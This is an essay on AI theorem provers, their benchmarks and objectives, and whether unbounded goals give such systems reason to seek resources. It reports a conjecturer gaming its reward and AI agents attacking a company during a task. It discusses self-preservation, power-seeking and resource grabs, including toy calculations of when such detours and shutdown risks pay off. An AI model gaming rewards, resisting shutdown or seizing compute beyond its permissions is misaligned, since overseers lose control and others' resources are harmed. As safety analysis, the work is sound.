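The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, to avoid these ambiguities. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, chose 68 of its 652 open problems for the benchmark. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with no human guidance. An attempt is limited to 72 hours of working time and $300, so a complete run costs at most $20,400. Epoch AI publishes the list of problems and the code that runs the models, so readers can count failures as well as successes.

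GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). With so few successes and only one attempt at each problem, a second run could plausibly solve none or five. Epoch AI also concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that writing a proof in Lean is harder than doing the mathematics alone. Not all of OpenAI's results had to be written in Lean, and its problems and model were different, so the 3% and 6% figures are not directly comparable.

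Open problems protect the benchmark against models that have memorised a solution, but only until somebody solves them. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have seen those solutions in training, because their training data ended in June or earlier, before any solutions appeared. Later models could have seen them, so Epoch AI may eventually need new problems, which a person would also have to choose.

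### Did any system pose its own question?

According to Taralej's report, some of OpenAI's October results were not set in advance. OpenAI does not claim this in its notice. A proof can yield a theorem that nobody asked for. The zeta result, for example, also rules out the hypothetical exceptions known as Siegel zeros, though mathematicians had been trying to rule those out for decades.

The announcements of November 2026 give no clear case either. They are described in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, from a humorous newsletter by therandomarchivist, which is weak evidence that the proofs are correct but enough to show where most of the problems came from. Anthropic published a paper, credited to Claude, with a claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from 1979 that is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. OpenAI released nine papers whose claimed results include a solution to the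 ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. All of these are famous problems that people had already posed.

Google's research agent Cogentic produced six papers on subjects such as integer factorisation and graph reconstruction. The newsletter lists only the subjects, so one of the papers could contain a question that the agent posed. The newsletter also describes Cinna Davis, a sixteen-year-old who works through open conjectures with GPT-6.2 Astra and had catalogued 168 entries by 26 November. She leads the work, although the model does much of the mathematics.

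People can give a system a less specific task than proving a conjecture. Willison quotes a prompt that Anthropic used in its search for cryptographic weaknesses. It told Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for hard findings. The prompt set a field and a standard but no particular question, and left Claude to judge what counted as hard.

The clearest case of a system writing its own statement is *PatternMiner* (2026). Its researchers took five problems from a survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley on positivity, which concerns why certain quantities in combinatorics are never negative. PatternMiner looks for a pattern in examples:

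1. A language-model agent trains small neural networks on the examples.
2. The agent studies how the networks work, partly by altering their components and watching the effect.
3. It turns what it finds into a conjecture.
4. It searches for counterexamples with mathematical software, and it can attempt a proof at any point.

The system wrote and proved conjectures related to four of the five problems. In a controlled comparison, rules based on evidence from altering components held up better on new cases. One of PatternMiner's new inequalities also settled two conjectures that other mathematicians had published. People chose the subject and the system wrote the inequality, but part of the evidence that it was worth proving comes from those existing conjectures.

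An agent that writes conjectures without such a starting point needs another way to discard dull ones. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses a reviewing model that scores each conjecture from 1 to 3 on interest, ambition and how far a proof would need new methods. A score of 1 for interest means that few people would care. The reviewer can also stop a conjecture or propose a revision. People wrote the scale, but a model applies it using its own judgment, so the scores can be manipulated in the same way as other measures of interestingness.

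Google DeepMind's agents, which draft proof outlines for AlphaProof to complete, proved a graph-theory conjecture that Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had generated thirty years earlier, in 1996. But people had kept the conjecture in circulation and decided to try it.

The table separates four choices. The entries for intermediate lemmas follow the developers' accounts.

| System or release | Field | Problem | Intermediate lemmas | Test of success |
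|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | Researchers | FAR, from published papers | FAR | AI checks and a filter for interest, then researchers for 15 results |
| Bolzano, large-scale runs | Researchers, by choosing the papers | A language model, from those papers | Bolzano | Human review of the most promising results |
| Banach space pipeline | Researchers | An agent, from marked passages | The agent | Human review |
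| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | OpenAI, from existing open problems | The model | OpenAI's view of significance, with Lean proofs for 42% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch AI | Thomas Bloom, from Erdős's questions | The model | Lean accepts a proof or disproof |
| PatternMiner | Researchers, using Stanley's survey | PatternMiner writes the exact statement | PatternMiner | A search for counterexamples and a proof |

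## In what sense is choosing what to prove an open-ended objective?

FAR found its own problems and PatternMiner wrote its own inequality, but each task was still finished once there was a proof. Even so, developers often describe systems that supply their own problems as open-ended. *LeanConjecturer* presents STP's self-made curriculum as a path toward open-ended learning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* starts from the idea that a system can, in principle, learn without limit through self-play. *OpenSIR* (2025), which describes a system that writes and solves its own reasoning problems, uses "open-ended" in its full title. The term can mean at least four things here.

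| Meaning | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endless supply of tasks | There is always another task, and each one can be finished | Proving 0 + 0 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1, and so on |
| Open-ended process | The results stay new to an observer, who can learn from them | Biological evolution |
| Unbounded objective | More can always be scored, so no result counts as finished | "Prove as many theorems as possible" |
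| Self-set goals | The system picks the task | PatternMiner's choice of inequality |

None of these guarantees the others. The list of sums never ends, but anyone can predict the next one, and a person wrote the rule that produces them. A person can tell a prover to "prove as many theorems as possible" without letting it choose its own goal. PatternMiner set its own goal and then reached it. Evolution keeps producing new organisms without an objective.

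### Results that stay new and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the second meaning precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended for an observer if and only if "the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable". The artifacts can be anything the system makes, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or theorems.

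Suppose the observer has seen the first $t$ artifacts and predicts a later one, number $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

However much the observer has seen, and whichever future artifact it tries to predict, a less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

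$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Seeing more of the sequence always makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

For example, the loss $\ell(t,T)=1-t/T$ meets both conditions. After 10 artifacts, the loss is 0.5 on the 20th and 0.9 on the 100th. After 50 artifacts, the loss on the 100th falls to 0.5. The process can continue forever while the loss stays below 1. An open-ended process therefore doesn't need any quantity that grows without limit, and the definition doesn't mention an objective.

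Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why their definition requires both novelty and learnability. If it shows random static, the observer eventually learns the pattern of the noise, and later pictures are no less predictable than earlier ones, so the static isn't novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, each one surprises the observer but doesn't help predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable. A program that prints random sums such as 48,271 + 90,318 = 138,589 is like the static. It may never repeat a theorem, but an observer soon knows everything about the sums except their random digits. An earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues discuss, requires only that something new to the observer always comes later. Whether the random sums meet it depends on what "new" means.

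The definition has no separate measure of interestingness. The observer's loss determines which features count, and the observer must choose that loss without knowing the system. The early discovery programs' difficulty in defining interestingness therefore becomes a difficulty in choosing the loss. For example, a mathematician who tries to predict the idea behind each proof will soon stop finding padded identities new, while an observer who scores the exact wording may continue to find them new.

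Some processes are open-ended only for a while. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept gaining surprising abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. Provers face similar limits. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* describes Minimo's space of goals as unbounded because it contains every conjecture in a formal theory. In practice, Minimo's conjectures can have at most 150 tokens, so their number is finite, though far too large to exhaust, and its network has a fixed size.

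Minimo's results come close to testing the definition, with the prover as the observer and the unlikelihood of a proof as the loss. An early version of the network, held fixed, assigned lower probability to the proofs of each new batch of conjectures than to those of the batch before, while later versions generally assigned the same proofs higher probability. These are roughly the patterns that novelty and learnability require, though only over a short run. The observer was also part of the system and had trained on its output.

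A human observer would probably judge the same run differently. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round said that

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\ \text{then } e^2=e\bigl(e\bigl(e\,(g^{-1})^2\bigr)\bigr).$$

The proof takes nine steps, but a mathematician sees at once that both sides equal the neutral element $e$. At the other extreme, a prover's theorems could become too complex for anyone to understand. Hughes and colleagues would then no longer call the process open-ended for human observers, because people could not learn from it.

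### The rules don't say which statement to prove

Minimo's developers argue that a mathematical system needs goals of its own. Chess has a fixed starting position and rules that determine who has won. In theorem proving, the starting position is a statement, and a proof assistant can check whether a proof of it is correct, but the rules of mathematics don't specify which statement to start from. The developers conclude that the player must choose the goal, and they call mathematics a game with intrinsic rewards.

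The argument is right about the proof checker, which accepts trivial and deep theorems alike. But the argument shows only that the goal must come from outside the rules. For example, a supervisor can give a student a problem, and OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems.

The argument also doesn't show how large the goal must be. Suppose a system has proved $n$ new theorems. Each of the following scores would determine the choice that the rules leave open.

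| Goal added to the rules | Score | Can the system finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove Goldbach's conjecture | 1 for a proof, otherwise 0 | Yes, if a proof exists |
| Prove ten new theorems | $\min(n,10)/10$ | Yes, at ten |
| Prove as many theorems as possible | $n$ | No |
| Prove more theorems, each worth half as much as the last | $1-2^{-n}$ | No, although the score stays below 1 |

All four goals are compatible with the rules of mathematics, so the argument shows that somebody has to supply an objective, but not that the objective must be unbounded. The last row shows that a goal can be impossible to finish even when its score has an upper limit. The first theorem adds 0.5 and the tenth only about 0.001, but every further theorem adds something.

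Similarly, the rules of chess don't say how many games to play. An unbounded space of possible goals also doesn't imply an unbounded objective. A prover could have infinitely many theorems to choose from and still have an objective that a finite number of proofs would satisfy.

Minimo's developers set its objective, which is to write conjectures that are hard for the current network but provable within its search budget. The network chooses only the individual statements. The reward is intrinsic because it depends on the network's own ability instead of on an outcome such as winning a game.

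### A bounded score in a loop with no finish

A reward for "barely provable" statements has a fixed maximum. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the conjecturer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score for relevance and clarity. The difficulty score is highest when exactly one of the prover's eight attempts succeeds, which gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and the Guide's score can't raise the product above this. The training program then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1, so the best conjecture of round 200 can't get a higher reward than the best conjecture of round 1.

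The same statement earns less reward as the prover improves, so the conjecturer has to write harder problems to keep earning the same reward. Minimo's developers say that the difficulty of its conjectures, measured against the current prover, should ideally stay constant.

This also means the score doesn't require progress. If the prover stopped learning, a conjecturer whose reward depends only on pass rates could write the same statements every round and get the same reward. The prover's learning is what pushes the conjecturer to write new statements.

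Hughes and colleagues' main example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, has the same structure. AlphaGo trained by self-play on games that each ended in a win or a loss. They count the sequence of strategies it produced as open-ended for human players, because the strategies surprised experts and people improved by studying them. A bounded reward can therefore drive an open-ended process. A model trained once on a fixed dataset fails their test, since an observer who can model the data eventually has nothing left to learn. The same reasoning suggests why a conjecturer that is no longer trained runs out of useful problems.

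The total reward grows with the length of the run. If each of $N$ conjectures in a round can earn at most 1, the total after $R$ rounds is at most $NR$, which has no limit as $R$ increases. But the conjecturer isn't trained on that total. Each conjecture is a separate episode in which the model reads a prompt, writes one statement and receives a reward. Adding a round doesn't increase the reward for earlier conjectures, and the researchers decide how many rounds there will be.

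In Minimo's training loop, nothing counts as finishing. Self-Guided Self-Play is different, because its conjecturer writes new problems only for targets that the prover hasn't solved. If the prover solved all 3,323 targets, the conjecturer would have nothing left to do. The researchers expect progress to level off before then. They model the share of targets solved after $C$ attempted proofs as

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

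Here $R_0$ is the share at the start and $A$ is the share the system would approach with unlimited computing. At $C=C_{\text{mid}}$ the system has covered half the distance between them, and $B$ controls how quickly it covers the rest. So the principle that nothing bounds self-play appears alongside an experiment with a fixed list of problems and an estimated ceiling. A prover can also stop improving even if its loop runs forever.

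### The designers' aim, the reward and the model

People can disagree about whether a prover has an unbounded objective because they mean different objectives. They may mean what the designers want, the reward that the training program computes, or whatever the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li aim for a prover that knows as many theorems as possible, out of an infinite set. This aim is unbounded, though they consider the number of theorems insufficient on its own. Their basic conjecturer moves at random and receives no reward, so there is no reason to think it has an objective, and the unbounded one belongs entirely to the researchers.

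A reward can also fail to express the designers' aim. Self-Guided Self-Play is meant to generate new problems that help the prover with its unsolved targets. When the Guide was removed, the conjecturer learned to write artificially complicated problems that earned the reward but didn't help the prover make progress on those targets. More than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and the conclusions became much longer. For one target, the full system wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the lengths of a triangle's sides, which is a useful case to solve first. Without the Guide, the conjecturer wrote a convoluted statement with several alternatives.

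After a long test run, the researchers read the problems it had produced and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. They also gave no reward for proofs that used Lean's `try` tactic, because the prover kept getting stuck in infinite loops with it, and deducted points from attempts that came close to the length limit. A reward based on a proof checker can therefore also reflect the researchers' choices.

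Knowing the reward isn't enough to tell what the model pursues, because training makes rewarded outputs more likely and several tendencies could produce those outputs. A conjecturer that writes statements the prover can barely prove might have learned to look for weaknesses in the prover, to write long inequalities, or to continue a prompt the way recent successful examples did. All three tendencies could lead to the same reward during training but to different behaviour with a different prover.

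*STP* describes its conjecturer's training as an incentive to write increasingly challenging conjectures. But the conjecturer's prompt contains a theorem, its proof and a lemma, not the current pass rate, so the model can't check whether its next conjecture is barely provable. The training program measures this afterwards and updates the model for the next round. If training stopped, the model would presumably keep writing statements of about the same difficulty. This suggests that the pursuit of ever harder theorems is a property of the whole training loop and need not be an aim of the model inside it.

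A bounded reward also doesn't guarantee that a model's aims will be bounded, because the model could learn a broader aim that earned the same reward in training. Hughes and colleagues list this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, among the risks of open-ended systems that act in the world. They also list specification gaming, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as the conjecturer did without the Guide. The published measurements of Minimo, STP and Self-Guided Self-Play cover proofs and problems, so they don't show whether the models pursue anything beyond the output they are producing.

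### How the methods compare

Most models trained to write problems are rewarded for difficulty, measured against the current solver. OpenSIR's difficulty score is highest when the solver's success rate is in the middle of a chosen range, and falls steadily towards both ends. OpenSIR also rewards variety and problems that need longer solutions. The system in *TTSR* (2026) has two roles. One, the teacher, analyses the other's failed reasoning during the test and writes variant questions aimed at its weaknesses. The teacher's reward combines difficulty with variety. TTSR has no proof checker, so it has to estimate which answers are correct.

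A different kind of objective rewards a conjecturer for the prover's later progress rather than its current pass rate. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) study problems on which a model failed in all 128 attempts. They reward a teacher model for how much a student improves on a set of hard problems after practising on what the teacher wrote. If $\theta$ is the student before practice, $\theta'$ is the student afterwards and $P_H$ is its success rate on the hard problems, the reward is essentially $P_H(\theta')-P_H(\theta)$. A barely provable statement that teaches nothing would score well if judged by its difficulty for the current prover, but it gets no reward here, while an easy statement that teaches a useful method can get a large one. *Learning to Teach* (2018) treats a student's training as one episode, which ends when the student stops improving,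 so an early lesson can be rewarded for progress much later. Both objectives are still bounded, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and the episode ends.

The table applies the distinctions to individual methods. "Chooser" means whatever writes or selects the problems.

| Method | What the system scores | Does the score have a ceiling? | What ends the work | Does training change the chooser? |
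|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover with one given statement | An accepted proof | Yes, 1 | A proof or the end of the budget | No, a person chooses |
| AlphaProof at test time | Accepted proofs of the target and its variants | Yes, for each statement | A proof of the target or the end of the budget | Unclear for the variant generator |
| *TTSR* | Difficulty and variety of questions | Yes for difficulty | The end of test-time training | Yes |
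| Minimo | Difficulty relative to the rest of the batch | Yes, the label "hard" | The researchers, after 5 rounds | Yes |
| STP | A low but positive pass rate, with filters | Yes, a maximum training weight | The researchers, after 48 rounds in Lean | Yes |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Difficulty multiplied by the Guide's score | Yes | Solving every target, or the end of the budget | Yes |
| *OpenSIR* | Middling success rate, solution length and variety | Yes for success rate | The researchers' choice of run length | Yes |
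| *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* | The student's improvement on hard problems | Yes, solving all of them | The researchers' choice of run length | Yes |
| Chen and Li's basic conjecturer | Nothing | No score | Nothing in the algorithm | No |

Among the trained choosers, OpenSIR comes closest to having an unbounded reward because it rewards solution length, but the longest answer a model can write limits that reward too. A conjecturer would have an unbounded reward if, for example, it earned a point for every theorem added to a growing library and the whole run were a single episode, because it could always score more by continuing. None of the systems in the table trains its chooser this way.

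## Would such an objective give a system reason to seek resources?

An unbounded objective, such as a point for every theorem added to a library, might give a system reason to acquire more computers, because with more computing power it can usually find more theorems. This worry comes from the thesis of instrumental convergence. The best-known illustration of that thesis is a machine with only one theorem to prove, so a goal that can be completed with a single proof is not obviously safe either.

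### Different goals, the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He argued that advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called drives.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea as a thesis about goals in general. Some things make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that aims to prove a theorem by next year has a reason to keep running until then, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive.

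Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because filing averts trouble that would interfere with their other aims. This partly answers an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence, and that being smart is different from wanting something. Bostrom also holds that intelligence and goals are separate, and his argument assumes only that a system has some goal and enough skill to see which means would serve it.

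The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the same reason in a passage that Taylor (2016) quotes. Russell writes that a capable system will seek physical and computational resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned ...".

### The machine with one theorem to prove

LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario in which people ask an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where the zeta function equals zero that has been open since 1859. The system turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and wipes out humanity in the process. The idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) attribute to him a version in which the machine consumes only the Earth. Bostrom's 2014 book uses the example to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", his term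 for a system converting most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense.

The goal here is to prove a single statement, and a proof would complete it, but the catastrophe happens while the machine is still searching for one. The argument that a prover with a fixed problem has nothing to gain from more resources therefore applies only after it has found a proof.

Bostrom also describes an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of π, a task that never ends. He argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. More computers would help both this agent and the Riemann machine until the Riemann machine finds its proof. After that, they would help only the agent calculating π, unless some doubt about the proof remains.

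Bostrom's argument is mainly about a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes new resources very easy to get. He adds that agents without such technology may often find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort. Today's provers are much closer to the second case.

### What the formal results assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and each state carries a reward. The proofs rely on symmetries in the environment. Suppose the options open from state A include a copy of those open from state B, meaning that renaming the states turns B's options into some of A's. Then for most reward functions, A gives the agent at least as much power as B. Power here is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over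 many possible goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates this theorem and a second one about actions. If two actions lead into regions that the agent will not otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of the other, moving into the larger region tends to be optimal. This holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

A small example shows where "most" comes from. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on "off" in a quarter of them. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should stay on.

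The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this guarantee to three quarters in one toy environment. It also says that dying immediately would be optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

These are counts over reward functions, but a prover has only one. As *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains, the result describes a pattern across many goals and doesn't establish when seeking power serves a particular goal. It also concerns agents that act optimally, which no trained prover does.

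The environment also determines what "power" means. If the states are positions in a Lean proof, the most powerful position is one from which many different proofs are still possible, so seeking power means avoiding tactics that lead to dead ends. The power-seeking theorem could hold there without implying anything about whether the prover would seek more computers, because the states don't differ in how many computers it has.

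Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks it may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. For example, a research system might have to choose between a faster machine and a better library of lemmas. If each would let it prove some theorems that the other wouldn't, neither clearly gives it more power.

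### A model in which resources unlock actions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model that represents resources directly. Its universe consists of separate regions, and the agent acts in each one. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the available strategy with the highest total value.

In the model, an agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state does not affect the agent's score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and produces something new at least once. Building solar panels is an example if they collect at least as much energy as was used to make them.

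| Theorem | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies | At least one best strategy takes resources from the region |
| 2 | As in theorem 1, and the resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them | Every best strategy takes resources from the region |
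| 3 | The agent cares about the region, but the improvement elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there | Every best strategy takes resources from the region |

Once a prover has an accepted proof and the maximum score of 1, no result can be better, so theorem 2 does not apply, but theorem 1 still can. If extra machines cost nothing, a strategy that takes them ties with one that leaves them alone, and the model doesn't determine which the agent follows. For a prover that scores a point per theorem, a better result is always possible, so theorem 2 applies whenever extra machines lead to extra theorems. It also applies to a prover with one unsolved theorem if the prover would find the proof only with the extra machines.

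*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* illustrates its model with an agent whose goal involves a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and which will probably want a lot of computing hardware. The example fits the model awkwardly because a literal maximiser would, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, have to be more or less omniscient, and an omniscient agent would already know the proof. Computing hardware matters only if the model treats it as something the agent needs before it can write the proof down. They suggest extending the model to agents with limited reasoning, which might have convergent reasons to seek computing power and hard-to-compute logical truths.

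### Three requirements

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes instrumental convergence as a step from the usefulness of power to the pursuit of it. Many agents will find power useful for their goals, and hence will pursue it. For a prover, that step requires at least the following:

1. More resources raise the score the system is working towards.
2. Some action available to the system obtains them.
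3. The system plans far enough ahead for the benefit to count.

The requirements also assume that the trained model pursues its score, which experiments on self-play provers have not tested. Whether the objective is fixed or unbounded matters mainly for the first requirement.

### What another hundred units of compute adds

Suppose that each unit of compute has an independent chance $p$ of proving a given theorem. Before the search starts, the chance of success with $n$ units is $1-(1-p)^n$. Going from $n$ units to $n+100$ adds

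$$(1-p)^n\bigl(1-(1-p)^{100}\bigr).$$

The table compares an easy theorem, a hard theorem, and a system that scores one point per theorem and finds one theorem for every 100 units.

| Compute | Easy theorem, $p$ = 1% | Hard theorem, $p$ = one in a million | One point per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 units | +0.634 | +0.0001 | +1 |
| Second 100 units | +0.232 | +0.0001 | +1 |
| Sixth 100 units | +0.004 | +0.0001 | +1 |
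| Hundredth 100 units | Practically 0 | +0.0001 | +1 |

For the easy theorem, almost all the value comes from the first few hundred units. The system that collects theorems gains a full point each time, as long as the supply of theorems doesn't run out. A hard fixed problem resembles an unbounded objective until somebody solves it. The hard theorem's column is nearly as flat as that of the unbounded objective, since the gain per unit falls by less than 1% over the first 10,000 units and doesn't halve until about 693,000.

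These are the gains a system would calculate before starting, and they fall because an earlier unit may already have found the proof. If a system has spent 500 units on the easy theorem without success, the next 100 units still have a 63.4% chance of working, the same as the first 100 did, so resources keep their value for as long as the problem stays open.

Failure can lower that value by making the system doubt that the theorem is provable. Suppose the system initially thinks it equally likely that each unit of compute has a 1% chance of finding a proof and that no amount of compute will work. After 500 failures, the probability that the theorem is provable has dropped to about 0.7%, and another 100 units add only about 0.004 to the chance of a proof. On the hard theorem, the odds would still be almost exactly even after 500 failures, because that many failures would be very likely even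 if the theorem were provable.

One proposed safeguard is for people to keep choosing the targets. The system would then no longer have the objective of collecting theorems without end, and once it solved a target it would have nothing further to score. But people like to choose hard targets, and a single one such as the Riemann hypothesis could give a prover as steady a reason to use more compute as an endless list would. A long list has a similar effect, since a system that has finished one of OpenAI's 4,000 problems still has thousands left. Having people choose the targets also defeats much of the purpose of a conjecturer, which is to find statements that people would not have thought of.

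An open-ended objective doesn't have to reward every theorem equally. If each theorem is worth half as much as the last, more compute soon adds almost nothing to the score, even though the system can never finish. The incentive to acquire resources depends on how quickly the gains shrink, not on whether the objective has an end.

### When a detour pays

Acquiring resources takes time that the system could spend proving theorems. Suppose that a system normally uses one unit of compute per step and can spend ten steps doubling its compute, during which it proves nothing. If it has $H$ steps in all, it will use $2(H-10)$ units with the detour and $H$ without. The detour gives it more compute only if

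$$2(H-10)>H,$$

which means that $H$ must be greater than 20.

The same threshold applies to all three objectives, because more compute raises the score for each. A system that collects theorems but looks only 15 steps ahead has no reason to make the detour, while one with 1,000 steps to prove a single theorem does.

The size of the gain differs, and so does the amount of risk worth taking for it. In the next table, the system has 1,000 steps, and a shutdown means a score of zero. The last column shows the highest chance of a shutdown at which the detour would still be worthwhile.

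| Objective | Score without detour | Score with safe detour | Highest acceptable chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy theorem | 0.99996 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.004% |
| Hard theorem | 0.00100 | 0.00198 | About 49% |
| One point per theorem | 10 | 19.8 | About 49% |

For the easy theorem, even a small risk outweighs the benefit. The other two objectives justify almost the same gamble, although only one of them can be completed. The comparison assumes that the system cares only about its expected score and is not averse to risk. *Superintelligence 12* mentions that risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that need few resources can each make ambitious investments less attractive. Only proving the easy theorem is a goal of that last kind.

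A system may discount later rewards instead of having a deadline. If each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the detour is worthwhile for the system that collects theorems when $2\gamma^{10}>1$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.933. Bostrom points out that discounting doesn't make an agent give up later expansion, because it shrinks both the future benefit and the value of what the agent gives up to acquire resources. In this example, the choice depends on the ten-step delay between the loss and the benefit. A system with $\gamma=0.9$ never has a reason to make the detour, while one with $\gamma=0.99$ has a reason to make it now or later.

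Developers could therefore train a system by rewarding each action only for its immediate merits, not for anything it makes possible later. Acquiring compute would then receive no reward, even if it helped the system prove many more theorems.

Long proofs make this hard to apply. A useful lemma often helps only many steps later, so somebody has to judge how promising it is when the prover states it. If a person does this, the system can learn only strategies whose value that person can recognise. If a model trained on eventual successes does it, the reward again depends on later results, through the model's estimates. Some methods for choosing problems, such as the one in *Learning to Teach*, also work because they take later results into account. A one-step reward limits what training reinforces, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will lack longer-term aims.

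### Does a checked proof end the matter?

A fixed problem and an unbounded objective differ most clearly after the prover succeeds, when only a prover with an unbounded objective can still benefit from more resources.

Bostrom argues that even a goal that seems to have an end point can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less to its expected score than the one before, but an agent that maximises that score will keep checking if no other action would raise it more and checking doesn't lower it in some other way.

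A proof assistant removes most of this doubt. Counting paperclips depends on cameras and other instruments that might be wrong, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks a finite proof by exact rules. If the objective is only that this kernel accepts a proof of a given statement, it is met once the kernel does so, and running the check again adds nothing.

If the objective refers to the mathematics instead of the kernel's verdict, there is again some doubt about whether the system has met it. The kernel might have a bug, the computer might have made an error, or the formal statement might not match what the mathematicians meant. Suppose that the remaining doubt is one in a million and that each independent check removes nine tenths of whatever doubt is left. The first check adds 0.0000009 to the chance of having succeeded, and the next adds a tenth of that. If checking used nothing the agent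 valued, another check would always be worthwhile, but if each check used resources worth a billionth as much as the proof, the agent would stop after three.

A small penalty can therefore end the checking. The binary reward used to train provers doesn't penalize compute use, but the attempt normally ends once the verifier accepts a proof, leaving no chance for further checks. The wording of the goal matters because "find a proof" is complete when the proof exists, while "make sure that the proof stays on record" gives an agent something to protect indefinitely.

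Another way to limit checking is to have the system accept any plan that passes a threshold, such as a 99.9% chance of success, instead of looking for the best plan. Herbert Simon suggested this approach, known as satisficing, in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that a plan to build a powerful agent to do the job would also pass the threshold. Satisficing removes the pressure to take every remaining resource, but it doesn't exclude plans that take many.

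### The actions open to the system

A prover can't act on a reason to acquire computers if none of its actions can obtain one. AlphaProof's network chooses Lean tactics, while the matchmaker sets its search budget. More compute could help the network prove a very hard theorem, but no Lean tactic can obtain it. This would be true even if the network had an unbounded objective.

A research agent that can run code, search the web and spend money has many more options, such as renting more machines, starting copies of itself or using somebody else's account. Any of these could help it prove a single hard theorem. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of AI agents that attacked a real company while working on a task with a fixed scorer.

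The comparison suggests that the actions available to a system matter more than the form of its goal. A system that collects theorems but can only write Lean code has less opportunity to take resources than an agent with one theorem to prove, a bank account and an internet connection. If two systems had the same access, an unbounded objective would still matter, because a system with a fixed problem might finish before it found a way to get more compute.

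In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates to get resources only as long as this serves its goals better than simply taking them. For a prover, renting machines is a form of trade. If renting is cheap and breaking into other people's machines is difficult and risky, the lawful route is also the better strategy. The model does not guarantee that this will remain true as systems become more capable.

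The two researchers also reject the argument that resources are so plentiful that a powerful system would leave people's alone. Energy on Earth would still be useful to the system even if it found more elsewhere. It would have reason to leave that energy alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded. They doubt this, since sunlight alone delivers about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. By the same reasoning, a prover with a large cluster could still benefit from other people's computers if it could get them with little effort.

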